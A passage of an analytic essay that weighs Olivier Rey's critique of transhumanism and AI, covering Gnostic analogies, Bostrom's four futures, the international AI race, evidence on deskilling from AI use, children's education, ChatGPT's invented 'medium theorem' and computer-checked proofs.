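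Rey adds a psychological explanation from the American historian Christopher Lasch. Small children depend completely on adults and imagine them to be all-powerful. They can't understand how the same parent can both satisfy and frustrate them, so they split the parent into a good one and a bad one. Gnostics split God in the same way, into a redeemer and a wicked creator. Rey thinks people who depend on technology fantasise about power because they are back in the infant's position. He ends with a playground riddle about something small, yellow and very frightening, which turns out to be a chick with a machine gun.

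The comparison with Gnosticism fits people who hope to leave their bodies behind by uploading their minds, but not those who want to keep their bodies healthy for a thousand years. Besides, many transhumanists are materialists, who don't believe in a spirit separate from matter. Rey replies that anyone who declares thought to be purely material is unwittingly an extreme idealist, because he speaks as a mind standing above matter. But by that reasoning the charge of Gnosticism would apply to everyone, whether they believe in a separate spirit or deny it.

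Rey nevertheless denies that transhumanism is a religion. Arendt aimed her joke about the shoe heel at sociologists who called anything a religion if it did a job religion had once done. By her test, giving people hope of salvation is not enough to make a movement a religion. The test is sensible, but hard to reconcile with Rey's remark, in the same discussion, that the divine survives in transhumanism in a "heretical and idolatrous" form. It also counts against the Gnostic label. If what people believe matters more than the role it plays in their lives, then transhumanists who believe in neither an evil creator nor an immaterial soul aren't Gnostics.

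### Fitting humans to a damaged earth

The material argument starts with the word "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American planners saw that the human body would be the weak link on long space voyages. In 1960 the researchers Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline argued in the journal *Astronautics* that it would be more logical to alter people's bodily functions to suit space than to supply them with an earthly environment there.

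Rey thinks we should see enhancement in the same way, as a means of surviving on an earth that is less and less fit for ordinary humans rather than as promotion to a higher condition. He quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who said in the 1950s that we had changed our environment so radically that we must now change ourselves. In a passage that Barahona Plaza quotes from the 2018 book, Rey calls transhumanism the consequence of how humans treat the nature around them. *« Sans limites »* (Le Dévédec, 2021), an ecological critique of transhumanism, opens with the philosopher Barbara Stiegler's demand for the reverse, that the old world should adapt to our ecosystems, bodies and minds.

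The history is right, but it doesn't show what enhancement is for today. Space agencies rejected the cyborg solution and have instead sent astronauts up in capsules full of air. On earth, too, people who suffer from the heat buy air conditioners rather than alter their bodies. Rey would have found better support in a 2012 paper by the philosopher Matthew Liao and two colleagues, who suggested making people smaller and intolerant to meat to limit climate change. They did propose altering humans because of what humans have done to the planet, but their proposal is unusual.

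Moatti found the same hope in the biologist Jean Rostand in the 1960s, well before most people worried about the climate. Rey replied that what used to be the next stage of progress has become a way to escape threats, and he gave Bostrom as the clearest example.

### Extinction or posthumanity

According to Rey, Bostrom lists four possible futures: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a stable plateau, and posthumanity. On this view, repeated collapse and a stable plateau become less likely the further ahead one looks, which leaves only extinction and posthumanity. Rey concludes that transhumanism is a "technological survivalism". He thinks its followers have about as little reason to rely on implants as other survivalists have to rely on their manuals.

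The summary of the four scenarios is accurate. On repeated collapse, *The Future of Humanity* argues that if each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or posthumanity, one eventually will, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. Much the same applies to a plateau, though a very stable government with strong surveillance powers might prolong it.

The timescale makes a great difference, however. Suppose, to invent a figure, that civilisation has a one-in-ten chance every thousand years of leaving the human range in either direction. The chance that it is still there after *n* thousand years is

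0.9ⁿ

That gives 99% after a century, 35% after 10,000 years and less than 0.003% after 100,000 years. The choice between extinction and posthumanity is then almost inescapable in the very long run, but that has almost no bearing on whether someone alive today should want an implant.

The paper also uses "posthuman" in an unusual sense. Meeting any one of several conditions is enough to count as posthuman, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare. Bostrom says explicitly that none of these requires directly modifying human nature, so Rey's version of the choice, in which humanity must "transhumanise" or disappear, doesn't quite match the paper.

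Bostrom expects economic growth this century to far outweigh the economic damage from climate change, and he thinks humanity could probably rebuild after a collapse, so he isn't trying to escape a ruined planet either. He worries most about future technologies, such as designer viruses and superintelligent machines, some of which are also supposed to lead to posthumanity. Rey is right to the extent that Bostrom also sees new technology as a possible rescue, since he thinks a civilisation with superintelligent planning and space colonies might be much harder to wipe out.

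The Seasteading Institute, founded in 2008 to put libertarian communities on floating platforms, is a much better example of survivalism. In a 2017 book, its president called 2050 a "deadly deadline" and predicted shortages of water, food, fuel, fish, phosphates and land. Rey paraphrases this as a plan to watch the shipwreck from the platforms.

### The curves since 2019

Rey's best point in this part of the lecture is that people who predict a complete break with the past assume a great deal of continuity. When they announce superintelligence and cyborgs, they extrapolate technical progress decades ahead and take for granted that investors will keep paying, factories and supply chains will keep running, and energy and raw materials will stay cheap. Rey thought that financial crises, climate disruption and failing ecosystems gave reason to doubt this. To explain why intelligent people ignored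 these threats, he quoted the investor Peter Thiel, who had observed that a fund manager gains nothing by thinking about nuclear war, since afterwards there would be no funds to manage.

Kurzweil's curves show performance in computing and other fields doubling every couple of years, and from them he derives a Singularity around 2045. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* is sceptical too, objecting that one could look at the whole world economy instead of a few fast-moving fields, and that it doubles only about every 20 years. Over 40 years that is a fourfold increase, compared with about a millionfold for something that doubles every two years. Bostrom also noticed that the predicted date kept receding. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence before 2023.

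But AI has advanced very fast since Rey spoke. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, was 8% when the test was introduced in January 2025 (Phan and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*). By November 2026 it had reached 74.2% (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Investment has also continued. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and their reported plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, October 2026).

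Rey was right that all this depends on scarce resources. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) gives an estimate that AI orders take about half of the available memory-chip capacity and a forecast that the average smartphone price will rise about 29% in 2026. But so far the shortage has hurt phone buyers more than it has held back AI.

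Radical life extension hasn't arrived. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. One likely reason is that proving a drug adds decades to human life takes decades, whereas a company can test a new AI model within weeks.

Rey doubted both superintelligence and cyborgs because of the material conditions they share. But researchers on AI and on ageing have lived through the same pandemic and the same rise in energy prices, and only AI has surged. This is a problem for an argument that treats the two together, since a lack of finance or electricity isn't mainly what is holding back immortality. Rey's other reason, that living bodies don't behave like computers, explains the difference better, but it gives no grounds for expecting AI to stall. His warning about supplies could still prove right, since he gave no date and seven years is a short time to test it.

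## AI as a race that cannot be left and a threat to human abilities

Shortages of chips or electricity may one day slow AI, but Rey doesn't think France can safely wait for that. In his June 2023 debate with Laurent Alexandre, printed in the Patriots for Europe Foundation's proceedings, he compared France's position to steering between the sea monsters Charybdis and Scylla. Charybdis is the external risk that whoever leads in technology will dominate everyone else. Scylla is the internal risk that people will lose their natural faculties as machines leave them fewer occasions to use them. He concluded that France must develop AI for the sake of its power while keeping its population in good working order. He and Alexandre agreed that France should not give up AI.

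### China and the chimpanzees

Rey uses history to support his claim about the external risk. In the 16th century, he says, China and Europe had roughly similar techniques. Europeans then created the mathematical sciences of nature, which from the 19th century gave rise to what he calls "technologies", meaning techniques that nobody could have imagined without those sciences. Britain used its new power to defeat China in the First Opium War, which began in 1839, and to open the country to opium grown in India. The Chinese call the following period the "century of humiliation".

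Rey quotes Hwuy-ung, whom he presents as a Chinese reformer exiled in Australia, on what China should learn from this. Hwuy-ung says a people must be strong to be happy, must be rich to be strong, and needs Western machines and science to be rich. Rey thinks any community that fails to keep up with AI will end up like 19th-century China.

Rey had discussed the same idea in 2019, using the example of Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had electrodes implanted in his own arm. Pièces et main d’œuvre (2018) quote Warwick's prediction, from the newspaper *Libération* in 2002, that people who refuse enhancement will become a subspecies, the "chimpanzees of the future". Rey found this brutal but worth thinking about. He said that even when technology no longer improves people's lives, it remains the main source of power, and dropping out of the race is dangerous as long as it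 continues somewhere.

The two examples don't support the same conclusion. Warwick was talking about individuals who refuse implants, whereas the British defeated China with ships and guns, not with better bodies. A country can have excellent AI without implanting chips in people, so Rey can reject transhumanism and still consistently want France to build AI. But if implants ever made soldiers or engineers much better at their jobs, his argument about China would mean France had to adopt them too. He could avoid that conclusion only by claiming that the advantage is small, which he can't know in advance.

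China's experience shows that it is dangerous to be far behind, but not that a country has to be in front. Japan was also behind in the 1850s, but it copied what it needed and escaped colonisation. AI is in some ways easier to copy than a fleet, since several companies publish models that anyone can download.

The logic of the race is easier to see with invented scores, where 4 is the best result for a country and 1 the worst.

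| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **France holds back** | France 3, other 3 | France 1, other 4 |
| **France races** | France 4, other 1 | France 2, other 2 |

France gets a better score by racing, whatever the other country does. The same is true for the other country, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. This gives France a good reason not to stop alone, but it also gives countries a reason to stop together, provided that each can check on the others. Rey's wording in 2019 is compatible with this, because no country would have to race if all the others stopped. But neither he nor Alexandre discussed a treaty in the debate. Alexandre said only that if France banned AI, its children would have Mandarin as their first language and French as a regional option.

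The countries in the lead use the same argument. Stubbs (2026), in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?*, reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley were resigning out of fear that AI could kill humanity. Regulation still wasn't on the agenda, because Americans thought slowing down would give the Chinese first place. If every country reasons this way, their shared claim that the race can't be left helps make it true.

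### Aragon and the amoeba

To illustrate the internal risk, Rey quotes the poet Louis Aragon, who reflected that progress gradually relieved him of a function and so led him to lose the organ. The more ingenious humanity became, the fewer physical tools of their own people would have left, until they risked becoming amoebas again. Rey says Aragon had already seen this coming in lift buttons. AI would do to thinking what the lift does to climbing stairs, and Rey imagines humanoid amoebas who can do nothing without a machine's instructions.

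If Aragon meant this as a biological claim, it is wrong. Someone who always takes the lift may get weak legs, but his children will be born with ordinary ones. Skills are different, because each generation has to learn them from people who have them. If all the surgeons who can operate without a robot retire, nobody will be left to teach that skill.

Rey also worried that a population that depended on ChatGPT would absorb its political opinions. He said its answers to a questionnaire had given it the profile of a mainstream Californian liberal. Researchers who tested ChatGPT in early 2023 also found that it leaned to the left. But a company can change its model's politics, so the dependence seems a more lasting problem than the model's particular leaning.

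Rey told the audience that the internal risk was no fantasy, and gave figures to show that the decline had begun:

- **Army recruits.** He said 70% of young Americans were unfit for military service. A Pentagon study in 2020 put the share who couldn't join without a waiver even higher, at 77%. But the commonest single reasons were weight, drugs and health.
- **Fitness.** He said adolescents had lost a quarter of their physical capacity in 40 years, a figure that the French Federation of Cardiology has publicised. Tomkinson, Lang and Tremblay (2019) combined tests of nearly a million children and adolescents in 19 countries and found a much smaller fall in aerobic fitness, about 7% between 1981 and 2014. Most of it came before 2000.
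- **Intelligence.** He said average IQ in Western countries had been falling for 20 years. In Norway, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found falling scores among conscripts born after 1975, and found the fall even between brothers, which points to a cause in the environment. The evidence for France is poor. A widely reported drop of about four points came from a sample of 79 people, and Gonthier and colleagues (2021) attributed it mainly to outdated questions in the test.

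The figures are partly right, but they are not evidence about AI, because all these declines began long before ChatGPT. The Norwegian one began before most people had the internet. Rey might answer that cars and television had already started the process that AI will complete. The fitness figures support that answer better than the IQ figures do, because cars obviously replace walking.

### Experiments with AI

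Better evidence has appeared since the debate. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. During mathematics practice, some pupils had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as that group.

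This supports Rey quite well, since the pupils looked more able while learning less. But GPT-4 got the problems wrong about half the time, so some of the damage may have come from bad explanations, which a current model would give less often. The hinting version's result also suggests that the harm comes from letting pupils copy answers, which a school could deal with without banning AI.

Rey talks of atrophy, which means losing an ability one already has, whereas the pupils failed to learn something new. A study of Polish doctors is more relevant to his claim. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It counts only examinations that the doctors did without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced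 AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648).

A fall of six percentage points among experienced doctors is alarming. However, nobody assigned the patients at random, and the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found on their own before. This suggests that something besides lost skill had changed.

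Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and wasn't significantly faster. The engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code.

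Not every study supports this view. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them AI suggestions. The agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled improved most. When the software broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from it. The larger gains among the least skilled also count against Rey's claim that technological tools make the intellectually rich richer and the poor poorer. However, the suggestions came from the best agents' conversations, so the less skilled agents were in effect getting good examples to study.

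None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to someone who grows up with AI. But they suggest that the internal risk is real and depends greatly on whether people use AI to avoid an effort or to get help with it.

### An hour a day on GPT-4

Rey and Alexandre disagreed most about children. Alexandre said that every family should have its children spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so that they would become its masters and not its slaves. Rey replied that he thought exactly the opposite, and that children need an education that keeps them away from AI if they are to use it well later.

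Alexandre complained that Rey had misunderstood him. He said he didn't want children on TikTok for 12 hours a day. He wanted them to read a lot and gain broad general knowledge, because AI would soon overtake narrow specialists. De Lorgeril reports that Alexandre was already arguing for the humanities at the time of his France Culture debate with Rey in December 2017, and that he said he was looking for a middle way between the "psychopathic" vision of the technology giants and religions that teach people to accept death. When Rey objected to his calling the brain a computer made of meat, Alexandre played the phrase down but didn't disown it. Rey wasn't persuaded, and in his essay on Genesis he called Alexandre a "propagandist".

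By 2023 their positions were closer than their tone suggests. Both wanted children to have a solid general education and adults to use AI, so they were arguing about the age at which people should start using it.

Rey's main reason is Simone Weil's idea that schoolwork trains attention. In her essay on school studies, she wrote that an hour spent on a geometry problem does pupils good even if they never solve it. A chatbot that supplies the answer in ten seconds removes the effort of attention she valued. Rey leaves out that Weil was thinking of prayer, which she regarded as the highest form of attention. Her claim also needs support from psychology, but experiments have mostly found that practice at one mental task improves that task and similar ones and does little for the mind in general. Pupils who struggle with geometry may therefore not become more attentive to other things.

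Rey also pointed to Silicon Valley parents who send their children to "tech-free" schools. Alexandre answered that such schools are rare and their importance greatly exaggerated, and he denied that the region's billionaires keep phones from their children. He is right that a few private schools prove little. Even if many engineers chose them, that would show what engineers fear without showing how screens affect children.

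As an examiner for Polytechnique, Rey saw Chinese and Vietnamese candidates overtake the French, and he credited their old-fashioned schooling. But foreign candidates for Polytechnique are a tiny, highly selected group. In the 2022 PISA tests, 15-year-olds in Vietnam averaged 469 in mathematics and those in France 474. Vietnam's result is impressive for a much poorer country, but it doesn't show that Vietnamese students are "much better" than French ones.

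He was right that Sweden had changed course. In 2023 its government put money into printed textbooks and dropped a plan for more digital schooling. Swedish ten-year-olds' reading scores in the international PIRLS study had fallen from 555 in 2016 to 544 in 2021. Still, "disaster" is too strong for a score 30 points above France's, and the pandemic began between the two tests.

Rey called TikTok an opium war in reverse, arguing that China limits children's use of its domestic version while pushing the foreign one on everyone else. China does limit screen time, but that doesn't prove it plans to stupefy Westerners. Its AI policy has since combined elements of both debaters' positions. Schools in Beijing have had to provide at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since September 2025, while national guidelines from the same year forbid primary pupils to use open-ended chatbots on their own.

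Rey didn't exploit a weakness in Alexandre's case. Alexandre said that technical knowledge now lasts less than five years on average, which would leave little point in training an eight-year-old on a particular chatbot. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, less than two years after the debate. Rey's remark that he grew up without computers and had no trouble when they arrived seems a better guide, although a future mathematician isn't a typical case.

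The argument continues in French politics. In the satirical piece *IA*, Roques (2026) mocked former prime minister Gabriel Attal for wanting children to start prompting in the cradle.

### Google and Virgil

Rey told the 2023 audience about an earlier debate with the philosopher Michel Serres, who died in 2019. Serres was delighted that Google could instantly find a line of the *Aeneid* that had come into his head, when the search used to take him half a day. Rey replied that Serres had a taste for Virgil because he grew up without Google, and that otherwise he might have looked up what the footballer Kylian Mbappé earned.

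Rey is the only source for this story, and Serres made a more serious argument than it suggests. In *Petite Poucette* (2012) he argued that people who hand over memory to machines free their minds for invention, as they had with writing and printing. Rey has a point, because a search engine is no use to someone who has no question. But millions of people grew up without Google and never read Virgil. Serres probably owed his taste for Virgil more to Latin lessons than to growing up without Google, and a school can teach Latin whether or not its pupils have phones at home.

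### Fermat's "medium theorem"

Rey thinks people need solid knowledge of their own so that they can tell when a machine is wrong, and he illustrated this with a joke about Fermat. French mathematicians speak of Fermat's "little" theorem and his "great" one, which in English is Fermat's Last Theorem. The great one says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when *n* is greater than 2. Asked about this, ChatGPT answered correctly. Asked about Fermat's "medium" theorem, which doesn't exist, it stated that between any two consecutive integers *A* and *B* there is at least one prime number *P*, with

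A < P < B

This is absurd. If *B* = *A* + 1, then *P* − *A* would be a whole number greater than 0 and less than 1, which doesn't exist. For example, there is no integer between 7 and 8, let alone a prime. The answer does resemble Legendre's respectable conjecture that there is always a prime between consecutive *squares*, such as 11 between 9 and 16. A reader who knows no mathematics could easily have believed the answer.

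Rey predicted that people would say the next model had fixed the error, and that new errors would then appear. He was right that chatbots would keep making things up. Three days after the debate, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

But mathematics itself has changed enormously. *Maths et IA* (Gastineau, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic solved hundreds of problems within a few weeks, some of them centuries old. The article opens with an imagined scene in 2035 in which the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is proved. AI actually helped to prove it in November 2026, the month the article appeared. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a complete computer-checked proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher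 wrote that proof in 11 days.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It would reject any proof of the "medium theorem", however fluently written. So in mathematics, software can now do much of the judging that Rey wanted people to do. People still have to check that the statement the computer verified is the one they meant. This takes knowledge, but far less than checking the whole proof.

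Many mathematicians don't find this enough. Étienne Ghys, permanent secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, had to rewrite an article on the subject for *Le Monde* because progress in AI had made his first version out of date. Lommé (2026), in *Mathématiques, passion et engagement*, quotes his view that a proof is a way of understanding as well as a certificate of truth. Lommé, a mathematics teacher, adds that AI may well prove new results, but asks what would then become of the pleasure and the adventure. *Au lendemain de la « mathocalypse », les mathématiciens explorent les implications de l'IA* reports that mathematicians at MIT, Harvard and two other American universities also insist on human understanding.

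Their objection holds up better than Rey's. He wanted people to understand mathematics so that they could catch the machine's mistakes. That reason weakens as the mistakes become rarer and proof-checking programs catch them. Ghys would want to understand the proof even if it were certainly correct. Weil's idea that the effort matters more than the result would have supported Rey's case better than his joke. Rey's original reason still holds outside mathematics, because no program can certify a diagnosis or a legal brief the way it can certify a proof.

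### The boilermakers of Cherbourg

The moderator asked whether AI would create a society of leisure, in which machines did the work while citizens turned to art and politics. Rey didn't think so. On visits to the Cherbourg shipyard that builds France's nuclear submarines, he had seen many people in clean rooms working with consoles and AI, but also boilermakers finishing the curve of steel plates with sledgehammers, accurate to the millimetre. He thinks it would be a mistake to concentrate all the intelligence in machines and treat everyone else as mere operators, because the boilermakers have an intelligence in their bodies that France must preserve. Likewise, he said, an army that flies drones with AI still needs soldiers on the ground.

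This example shows that a sophisticated product can need very skilled manual work. It is weak evidence of how many people will have jobs, because most workers don't build submarines. Alexandre feared something worse, a society split between gods who master AI and useless people on a universal income. He proposed that everyone "gallop" to stay complementary to the machine.

Events have so far been less dramatic than the question or Alexandre's answer suggested. The moderator cited IBM, whose chief executive had said that AI might replace 30% of 26,000 administrative posts, or 7,800. In 2025 the chief executive said that AI had taken over the work of a few hundred human resources staff, and that IBM's total employment had risen because it hired programmers and salespeople. AI has improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about the next few years.

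### Hillary Clinton's cow

Rey's practical advice is to have technology while knowing how to do without it. He ended his 2019 lecture with a story about Hillary Clinton, who as First Lady visited a village in Bangladesh where small loans allowed women to buy cattle. A villager asked her whether she had a cow. Clinton didn't, and didn't need one, since somebody brought her milk whenever she wanted it. But if the supply chain between the cows and her refrigerator broke, the villager would be better off than Clinton and most people in rich countries.

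Rey apologised to his audience for such a "desperately flat" conclusion, and said he preferred something dull and true to something brilliant and false. The conclusion is sensible and fits the evidence on skills, but it is demanding. The villager can do without the supply chain because she spends her days looking after a cow. Similarly, someone who wants to remain able to write, navigate or diagnose without AI has to keep doing it regularly, even when AI would be quicker or better.

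Some institutions already make that sacrifice to preserve a skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006, then resumed about ten years later because satellite navigation might fail or an enemy might jam it. The navy could easily choose which skill to preserve because it knew which system might fail and what sailors had used before. The choice is harder with AI, which can take over parts of almost any job. Following Rey's advice in a hospital might mean having doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, and they might then miss a few patients' adenomas that the software would have found.
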